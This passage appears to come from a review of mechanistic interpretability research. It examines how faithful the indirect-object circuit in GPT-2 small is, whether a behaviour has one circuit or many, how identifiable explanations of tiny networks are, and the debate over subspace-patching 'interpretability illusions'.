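| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 2 | +3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

By the usual formula, this circuit is 100% faithful. Yet its preference is only half as strong as the model's on prompt A, and it gives the opposite answer on prompt B. Calculating the percentage for each prompt before averaging gives 50% and −200%, for an average of −75%.

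In the real data, calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging raised the score instead of lowering it. Scores on individual prompts varied very widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can easily occur when the model is almost undecided, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. The original 87% is a correct average, but it doesn't show that the circuit accounts for 87% of the model's performance on any given sentence.

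### Strict tests and random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formally tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. The circuit's logit difference should be higher than the full model's about as often as it is lower. After the circuit is removed, the model's remaining performance should be unrelated to the intact model's performance. Each connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added at random.

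The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, and none of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed all three. Two small circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand did pass them all, so the standard is achievable in principle.

The first failure adds little to what Wang and colleagues had reported, because a circuit that recovered exactly 87% on every prompt would fail that test every time. The second is more informative, because it means that the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task after the circuit is knocked out. The third confirms that the circuit includes parts it doesn't need.

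The same study found the circuit significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The circuit may leave some things out, but it contains parts that even random circuits that large tend to miss or disrupt.

### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

The three-step algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, because the second step discards both and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues had already used this to cause errors in the model. When they added a sentence that repeats the indirect object, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. It was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject instead. They had run only the full model on these prompts, not the circuit.

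In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on two sets of altered prompts. The first set added a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", between the trip to the store and the gift of the drink. The other set added a second sentence about Mary, so her name appeared three times.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
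|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model performed worse on the new prompts, as expected if repetition counts against a name. The circuit's performance barely changed, and on the third set it was as good as before, even though the algorithm the circuit supposedly carries out should have failed completely.

The way the circuit was tested explains this result. In the published circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads have a role only at the second "John", so the knockout replaces their activations at every other position with averages, including at the second "Mary". The circuit can then detect only the repetition of "John", which is always the wrong answer, so the ablation itself singles out the name to avoid. This causes no problem on the original prompts, because "John" is the only repeated name. Nainani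 and colleagues call the effect "S2 Hacking", after the label for the subject's second occurrence.

One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

The researchers then repeated the original search on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, but the circuit was missing some of the connections that feed into them. Adding ten connections from the second "Mary", and another ten from the third where there is one, brought the circuit's logit difference below the model's, to 77% and 78% of it. With these connections, the repetition of "Mary" also weakens the circuit's preference for "Mary", which is why the model does worse on such prompts.

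GPT-2 small still gets most of these prompts right, and nobody has fully explained how. Two of the S-inhibition heads strongly favour the repeated "John" even in the full model. Name order also plays a part, since the model does better when the indirect object comes first, and one of the previous-token heads attends mainly to whichever name appeared first.

Nainani and colleagues present this as evidence that circuits generalise well. It supports that conclusion for the heads, but it weakens the case for the three-step algorithm. A model that discarded repeated names would have no basis for choosing "Mary" here. The algorithm therefore describes what these heads achieve when exactly one name is repeated, and the model has some other way of weighing two repeated names against each other.

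### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small rarely fails at the original task, so agreement with the model is a weak test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counted 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. A program that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time, without containing any information about how the model works.

The researchers scored the circuit separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When they replaced the ablated activations with averages, the circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two candidate names, the circuit gave the correct answer on the other 85% of the model's errors. When they used activations from other prompts instead, the circuit matched 40.6% of the model's errors and 91.2% of its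 correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors only because they are close calls, which any small disturbance could tip the other way. They paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The circuit matched 94.9% of those correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors, whereas a small disturbance should have upset both about equally.

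Circuits found by automatic methods had the same weakness, even though some of the methods are designed to match all of the model's output, not just its right answers. On the same test with averages, these circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors.

Next, the team searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. They considered 3,574 combinations of a head and a position outside the circuit and restored 63. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on the correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Because the model got most prompts right, this small drop amounted to 106 lost matches, compared with 137 gained on the errors.

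Almost any change that makes a circuit less accurate will reproduce some of the model's errors by chance, so the 63 additions need to be compared with controls. Random additions of similar structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors, and at most 41.3%. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the subject, until it agreed with the model's correct answers equally often, reproduced 20.4%. The 63 additions evidently capture something specific about where this model goes wrong.

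### The same heads, with more inputs

The enlarged circuit, which adds parts missing from the original, also reproduces some of GPT-2 small's errors. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small and the enlarged circuit both wrongly predict "Courtney", while the original circuit predicts "Sara".

Zhang and colleagues traced many of these errors to the object in the sentence. When they replaced the information that the restored heads carry from the object's position with what the heads would carry if the object were "snack", 107 of the 137 recovered errors became correct answers. Holding the S-inhibition heads fixed during the replacement eliminated 68 of those corrections. So the object influences how strongly the model avoids the subject, which the three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect. The team does not know which property of the word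 is responsible.

They also took the altered signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers in the enlarged circuit and patched it into the original circuit. This alone reproduced 120 of the 137 errors, which indicates that the wrong answers run through the same heads as the correct ones.

This fits the results on doubled names, and together they make a strong case for the head types. Name movers, S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repetition do similar jobs on prompts that Wang and colleagues never used to find them, and even when the model is wrong. The label "backup" is less secure, since some of those heads may be doing the same thing all the time. (Whether another set of heads could pass the same tests is a separate question.)

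The later work contradicts the stronger claim that these 26 heads, acting only at their assigned positions, account for how GPT-2 small does the task. The heads also need inputs from other words, other heads and MLPs that nobody has explained. The 87% was measured under conditions that supplied some of these inputs or cancelled out their effect in the average. Wang and colleagues had claimed only that the circuit does most of the task, and they reported that it failed their hardest tests.

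## Whether a behaviour has one circuit or many

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, present evidence against the assumption that a model carries out each behaviour with one particular set of parts, which any good search should find. They call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. It is implicit in how researchers usually write about "the" circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects.

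A model with backup heads can still have one main mechanism, so redundancy alone doesn't contradict the assumption that a behaviour has one circuit. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the undamaged model uses several mechanisms for the same behaviour.

### Two subgraphs with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues treat GPT-2 small as a graph with roughly 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to another. Their search keeps the model's weights fixed and learns which edges to include in a subgraph. It rewards the subgraph for getting the task right and penalises it for each edge it includes. It also penalises the subgraph if the rest of the model can still do the task. After finding one subgraph, the researchers search again with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

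On the indirect-object task, this produced two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each preferred the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. They had 96 edges in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{edges in both}}{\text{edges in either}} = \frac{96}{2351} \approx 4.1\%$$

Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The real pair share about twice that, which is still very few. Pairs for grammar tasks and a Python task overlapped by 5 to 11%. The components overlap much more than the edges (64% for the indirect-object pair), but each subgraph includes around 70% of the components, so even random choices would overlap by more than half.

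The team then ran the search twenty times and found subgraphs that averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all twenty. Twenty runs without the overlap penalty, each from a different random starting point, had 20 edges in common, so the penalty is not the main reason the subgraphs share so few edges. The penalty has more effect on the overlap between two subgraphs, which was 18.5% without it.

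The 11 edges that the runs share look much like a common core, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs do not converge on one. These edges alone still solve over 90% of the prompts, and twenty random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them.

### Three edges that solve most of the task

Starting from those 11 edges, the team searched for the smallest subgraph that still worked and found one with three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, this subgraph picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

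The wiring suggests how three edges could be enough to solve the task. The head is one of the two negative name movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. In the three-edge subgraph, the head's queries and keys receive no information about the text, so it should spread its attention evenly over all the words. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than the logit of "Mary", which occurs once. If this reading is correct, the subgraph solves the task by a method that the model does not normally use.

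Chen and colleagues also tested whether any of the three edges is essential. Cutting any one of them in the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The three edges form a single chain, so one cut already blocks it. The damage from a second cut must therefore involve other routes through the same components.

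The three edges matter more as a group. When the researchers barred the search from using any of them, it found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It did find good subgraphs when they split the prompts by name order and searched each half separately. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that even the three-edge core is dispensable.

But the split makes the task much easier, because the right answer is always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other. A subgraph could pass either test by favouring the name in a fixed position, without detecting that a name is repeated. The result shows that the core is unnecessary for two simpler tasks, which is weaker evidence that it is unnecessary for the original one.

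### What the model uses and what it could be made to do

If a subgraph does the task alone, its edges are sufficient when the rest of the model is silenced, but they may not produce the answer when the whole model is running. The three-edge example illustrates this difference, and three features of the method widen it.

One concern is zero ablation, which may put the model in abnormal states. The choice of ablation can decide the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tests every subset of certain groups of neurons in trained language models, reports that zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely" about the same neurons. Another concern is that the score only measures which of two names is more probable. A subgraph can score perfectly even if its margin between the names differs from the model's, or if it ranks a third word above both. Finally,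 the search optimises tens of thousands of edge choices for that score, so it may assemble a working subgraph from parts that do not normally work together. Running the same search on a network with random weights would be a useful control.

Chen and colleagues also used Edge Pruning, an existing method, with resample ablation instead of zero ablation. When they scored the circuits only on the task, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they required the circuits to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, the minimum overlap rose to 34%. Zero ablation is therefore not the only source of the variety. A good part of it comes from the lenient score, although the circuits were still far from identical under the stricter one.

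Chen and colleagues reply that the alternatives are "already present and active during standard model operation". They regard each subgraph as one of many valid ways to perform the task, and they still consider circuits meaningful and causally relevant. But most edges in a running model carry some signal, so the fact that the alternatives are active does not show that they determine the model's answer.

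One result counts against the idea that the two large subgraphs work independently. Removing the first from the model leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the second subgraph depends on the 96 shared edges, or the other remaining edges interfere with it. A more direct test would be to keep the whole model running, replace only the activations carried by one subgraph's edges with those from a prompt that has a different answer, and check whether the model's answer changes to the other prompt's answer.

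### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a theory of why there should be many circuits. They assume that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output. A large model has an enormous number of possible subgraphs, and if there are more subgraphs than distinguishable outputs, some must produce nearly the same total. With enough subgraphs, at least two of these will also have few edges in common. Small differences in the total don't change the model's answer as long as that answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

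The argument shows how such pairs could arise, but its assumptions are strong. Edge contributions may add up approximately when the change to the model is small, but these experiments remove about 96% of the edges. The counting also shows only that two subgraphs agree with each other. Both could still differ from the full model, so the proof has to assume separately that they stay close to it.

The proof also depends on the size of the test set. It uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts, and therefore at most $2^{156}$ subgraphs. In the proof's bound, each additional prompt at least doubles the number of distinguishable outputs, so with 156 or more prompts the counting no longer guarantees a match. The experiments are better evidence for multiple circuits than the theorem is.

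### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check all the candidate circuits in a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough for an exhaustive search. They asked whether the field's criteria allow only one explanation of a network's behaviour. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value.

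Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

The researchers listed the possible circuits in a tiny network and ran each one with everything else removed. Of these, 85 had perfect accuracy. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total.

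They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each match using Geiger and colleagues' method of making corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network. Two candidate algorithms gave 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each. These tests keep the rest of the network running, so deleting parts can't be the only cause of the ambiguity.

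Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow these to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the researchers saw no further significant drop beyond four gates. Language models are far larger than these toy networks, which might increase the number of explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which might reduce it. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

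Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Identifying which algorithm the network runs requires a stricter criterion, and the researchers suggest that an explanation should also have to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

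### Different edges, same computation

Different subgraphs can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and added a mixed control. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

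Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for copying tokens differed between frequency bands and were systematically larger for rare tokens. They call the apparent difference in how the models copy rare and common words "phantom specialization", because edges found only for one band also improved performance on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and swapping internal activations between bands indicated that the activations were interchangeable.

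They attribute it to the search method, ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. If either of two edges can do a job, ACDC may remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Small differences in the data can change which one it removes. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that did the same thing. Chen and colleagues saw the same sensitivity on the indirect-object task, where changing the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer gave circuits averaging 353 edges, of which 174 appeared every time.

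A common way of scoring circuits can hide all this, because it keeps every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. In the Pythia experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with keeping only the edges the search had selected.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and find one circuit that conceals two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits found for either task alone failed on the other, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12, where 1 matches the full model. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, but its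 high faithfulness did not indicate that it combined two tasks.

Variants of what people regard as one task can also use different circuits. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as indirect-object sentences with two or three people. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way transfer may only mean that one circuit contains the other.

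### How similarity depends on the comparison

Overlap is a poor measure of whether two circuits do the same thing, and it depends on choices that papers often leave unstated. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that two methods of scoring components gave circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits for two different tasks, found with one of those methods, overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

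Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in simple logical proofs, so that the rules were known and fixed. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training forced 75% of its weights to zero. The two models seemed to share many attention heads when the researchers selected each model's top ten by a fixed rule. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout and sometimes close to a random baseline.

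Some of Sheng and Fu's comparisons held up better. In models trained further on multi-step proofs, they identified components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its individual steps. Removing these components from the sparse model reduced accuracy on combined proofs but mostly did not affect accuracy on the individual steps. This result concerns what the components do, so it doesn't depend on how overlap between circuits is counted. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report which graph they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

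### Published circuits as an answer key

Some tests of automated research also assume that there is a single correct circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.1 designs experiments to work out what each part of a known circuit does. They used another language model to compare its explanations of six circuits with those published by human researchers. The system did fairly well, but so did a simpler version that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments.

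In some cases where the system disagreed with the answer key, the key was wrong. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An accurate description of that head could have received a lower score for not matching the published label.

Agreement was also hard to interpret, because Claude could list the indirect-object circuit's heads and their roles from memory, without any experiments. To see how much the system relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy barely changed at moderate levels of noise but fell substantially when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain its performance, though it may have helped when the evidence was still partly readable.

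Haklay and colleagues propose checking whether heads that supposedly do the same job are interchangeable. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's output changes. The published groups for the indirect-object circuit scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28, where higher scores mean more coherent groups. The method doesn't rely on the published labels, but it takes the list of heads as given, so it can't show whether a different circuit would have done as well.

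### One search reported as the mechanism

The faulty standard was to run one search, check that the resulting circuit was faithful, and report it as the mechanism. Faithfulness shows that a circuit passes a particular test, but not how many other circuits would pass it. Looking for others by repeating the search with different random seeds, orderings and prompts takes comparatively little work. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs agree on, and testing each circuit on the conditions that produced the others.

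Repeated runs can still mislead if they all share the same bias, so claims about what a model uses also need experiments on the intact model. Wang and colleagues tested the S-inhibition heads this way, and their result holds no matter how many other subgraphs can solve the task in isolation.

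## Subspace patching: the illusion argument and the reply

Researchers describe circuits in terms of whole components, but one component can carry several signals. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, for example, pass on both which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Researchers separate such signals by patching a single direction in the activations and leaving the rest unchanged.

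Let $h$ be a component's activation in the current run, $h'$ its activation on another prompt, and $u$ a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

The dot product is the gap between the two activations along $u$. Adding that multiple of $u$ closes the gap, so the result matches $h'$ along $u$ and matches $h$ in every perpendicular direction. For a subspace of several dimensions, the researcher picks perpendicular directions that span it and adds one such term for each.

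Patching along $u$ can make the model answer as though one feature of the prompt had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this doesn't show that the model represents the feature along $u$, because the patch can switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use. They called the mistaken inference an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who had developed the main method for finding such directions replied that there was no illusion.

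### How researchers find a direction

Nobody can try every direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, uses training to find one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure in detail. In outline, it works like this:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the repeated name came first in the sentence. The researcher also chooses a place in the network and the number of dimensions the variable might occupy there.
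2. For a pair of prompts, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer on the first prompt if the variable had its value from the second.
3. The researcher runs the network on the first prompt and patches a candidate subspace from the second.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace, over many such pairs, until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

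The share of matching answers on new pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

DAS can find structure that neuron-by-neuron patching misses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of objects and classifies whether both pairs have the same relation, "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. Geiger's team could not find those intermediate results in separate groups of neurons, but found them after rotating the axes of a layer's activation space. The team took this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm, with its variables spread over many neurons.

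### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input $x$ to its output. The first unit, $h_1$, equals $x$, but nothing reads it. The second, $h_2$, is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed. The third, $h_3$, equals $x$ and carries the signal:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

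Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The two activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$. The component of this difference along $u = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$.

| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Replace both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
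| Patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch changes the output exactly as replacing $h_3$ does, but without changing $h_3$. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely has no effect on the output.

The direction combines a causally disconnected component, $h_1$, which differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, with a dormant component, $h_2$. Changing $h_2$ could affect the output, but it has the same value on every input, so copying it from another run does nothing. The patch takes the difference between the runs along the combined direction and adds it back along that direction, so variation in $h_1$ pushes $h_2$ to a value it never normally has. The effect is strongest when the direction contains equal parts of both components.

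In a transformer, the MLPs are the obvious place to expect this. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers that are added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space, three quarters of the total, are therefore causally disconnected from the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Suppose an early head writes a feature into the residual stream, a later head reads it, and an MLP between them plays no part in the task. The MLP still receives the feature in its input, so its neurons vary with it, including along disconnected directions. Its output matrix can also produce any vector in the residual stream, including the one the later head reads, so there is a dormant direction too. The argument depends on the feature surviving the MLP's nonlinearity, and the researchers'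 measurements on ordinary text suggest that it mostly does.

This argument doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. To test that, the researchers trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the output of the trained MLP. This patch had an even larger effect than the patch they had found in the trained MLP.

### The order of two names

As a real example, they used the signal in GPT-2 small that determines whether the name movers avoid the first or the second name. They patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". A successful patch makes the model prefer "John", the wrong answer.

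They used DAS to learn one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Both locations lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to the task. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in the training prompts.

The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A share above 100% means the patch tended to reverse the preference.

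| What the researchers patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the one in the three-unit network. Patching the direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the effect also disappears without the direction's disconnected part. The patch makes the MLP's output strongly reflect the order of the names, which it hardly does in normal runs.

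Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as real. Later layers can use every part of the residual stream, so for this comparison the researchers counted as connected only the 192 of its 768 dimensions that the three name movers use to compute where to attend. The learned direction lies mostly within those dimensions, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. It also resembles a direction that the researchers computed without DAS, by finding the change that would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

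The location of the patch also matters. A signal can easily bypass an MLP but not the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers pass forward at the last token.

A binary feature might need more than one dimension, so they repeated the test with 100. Patching the learned subspace in the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference. When they split each of its directions into a connected and a disconnected part and patched all the parts together, this removed 17%. In the residual stream, a similar split left the effect about as strong as before (190% and 200%).

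### Swapped facts and rank-one edits

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. The researchers took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, covering eight relations. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it would make the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt. This often worked, but patching only the connected part of the direction did not, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the later conference version, reports that the difference between the two subjects' activations has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part of the direction.

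These patches are closely related to ROME's edits. Let $W$ be the MLP's output matrix. A patch changes the MLP's output by $((h'-h)\cdot u)\,Wu$, while a rank-one edit that turns $W$ into $W + ab^{\top}$ changes it by $(b\cdot h)\,a$. The two changes are identical if

$$a = \big((h'-h)\cdot u\big)\,Wu \qquad\text{and}\qquad b\cdot h = 1$$

Many vectors $b$ satisfy the second condition, and ROME's formula gives the one that least disturbs other inputs. So every such patch has a rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token. The edit also affects all other tokens, but this made little difference in the experiments.

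In the preprint, the researchers also started from a set of ROME edits and looked, for each one, for a direction along which a similar intervention would imitate the edit. The match was close in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the rewrite score, which measures how much the new answer's probability rises, fell below 0.001.

This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME works at layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact. An edit can use a dormant direction in an MLP that does not store the fact, though the result does not show that any particular layer lacks the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider the use of a dormant direction a flaw in ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

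### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, object first to the definition. One of the tests for an illusion is to remove the disconnected part of a direction and see whether the patch still works. They apply this to $h_3$ in the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the real path. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so moving along $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ has no effect on it, and $h_3$ splits into that vector and a connected remainder:

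$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

When Wu and colleagues patch only the remainder from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test classifies the real path as an illusion.

The 20% depends on the remainder having a length of about 0.45 rather than 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the whole effect survives, contrary to a footnote in the reply, which states that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the suspect direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, then passes the test too, because its connected part points the same way as that of $h_3$. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the real path. Either way, the test fails to pick out the suspect direction in the example meant to explain it.

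Their general argument does not rely on this arithmetic. Ordinary inputs make a layer's activations vary in certain directions, and there is no reason to expect that variation to avoid the directions that the next layer ignores. A direction that faithfully tracks a feature will therefore usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that the phenomenon is common in MLPs, but call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They would treat any convincing cases found in real models as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

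They also think the cases Makelov and colleagues found come from how that team trained and scored the directions. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets about 92% of the prompts right. They had seen interchange intervention accuracies around 85% in their own work on another model, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The share of logit difference removed can also exaggerate an effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the patch has removed about half of the logit difference, even though the probability has barely changed.

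That example is far from the actual data, however. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on these prompts was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of the logit difference would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter even if it cannot switch the answer alone.

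The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. The experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts and scored it on the same pair. In effect, a direction only had to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and many directions could probably do that without representing anything general about facts. This undermines the patches as examples of what DAS finds when researchers use it properly. The criticism matters less for the link to ROME, which also edits one fact at a time, and it does not apply to the name-order experiment, where the test prompts were new.

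Wu and colleagues then ran the name-order experiment themselves and got nearly the same numbers, about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues also think this MLP plays no real part, but the two teams disagree about whether a partial effect there shows that the method can mislead or is just a poor result.

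### A shared author

Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises. That paper's preprint does not list him as an author but thanks him for help with parts of the writing and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative".

The published version keeps the title, the word "illusion" and the main results. Its introduction adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits to a small dataset, which is closer to the reply's view. It also describes the variable that DAS can miss as one the model uses "in a wide range of contexts", whereas the preprint described it only as one the model uses. However, the main text omits the preprint's long discussion of what justifies calling a direction illusory, the question on which the two papers disagree.

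### Must the pathway be active on normal inputs?

In that discussion, Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation of a model, and that an MLP with no overall effect might contain two meaningful subspaces whose contributions cancel out. Patching one of them would then stop them cancelling and reveal a real mechanism. They think this is unlikely because their argument predicts such subspaces in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task. The result with random weights also suggests that it is unlikely.

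The disagreement is about whether an explanation of a model's behaviour has to use pathways that are active when the model runs normally. Makelov and colleagues argue that a patch does not explain the behaviour if it works only by activating a dormant direction, while Wu and colleagues argue that such a patch still reveals a fact about the network's causal structure.

Requiring a patch to keep the activations normal isn't enough, because even the accepted patch creates a combination that never occurs on ordinary inputs. In the three-unit network, those inputs always give $h_1 = h_3$, but the accepted patch produces $(1, 0, 5)$. Each unit in $(1, 0, 5)$ still has a value it takes on some ordinary input, whereas the second unit's value in $(3, 2, 1)$ never occurs on ordinary inputs.

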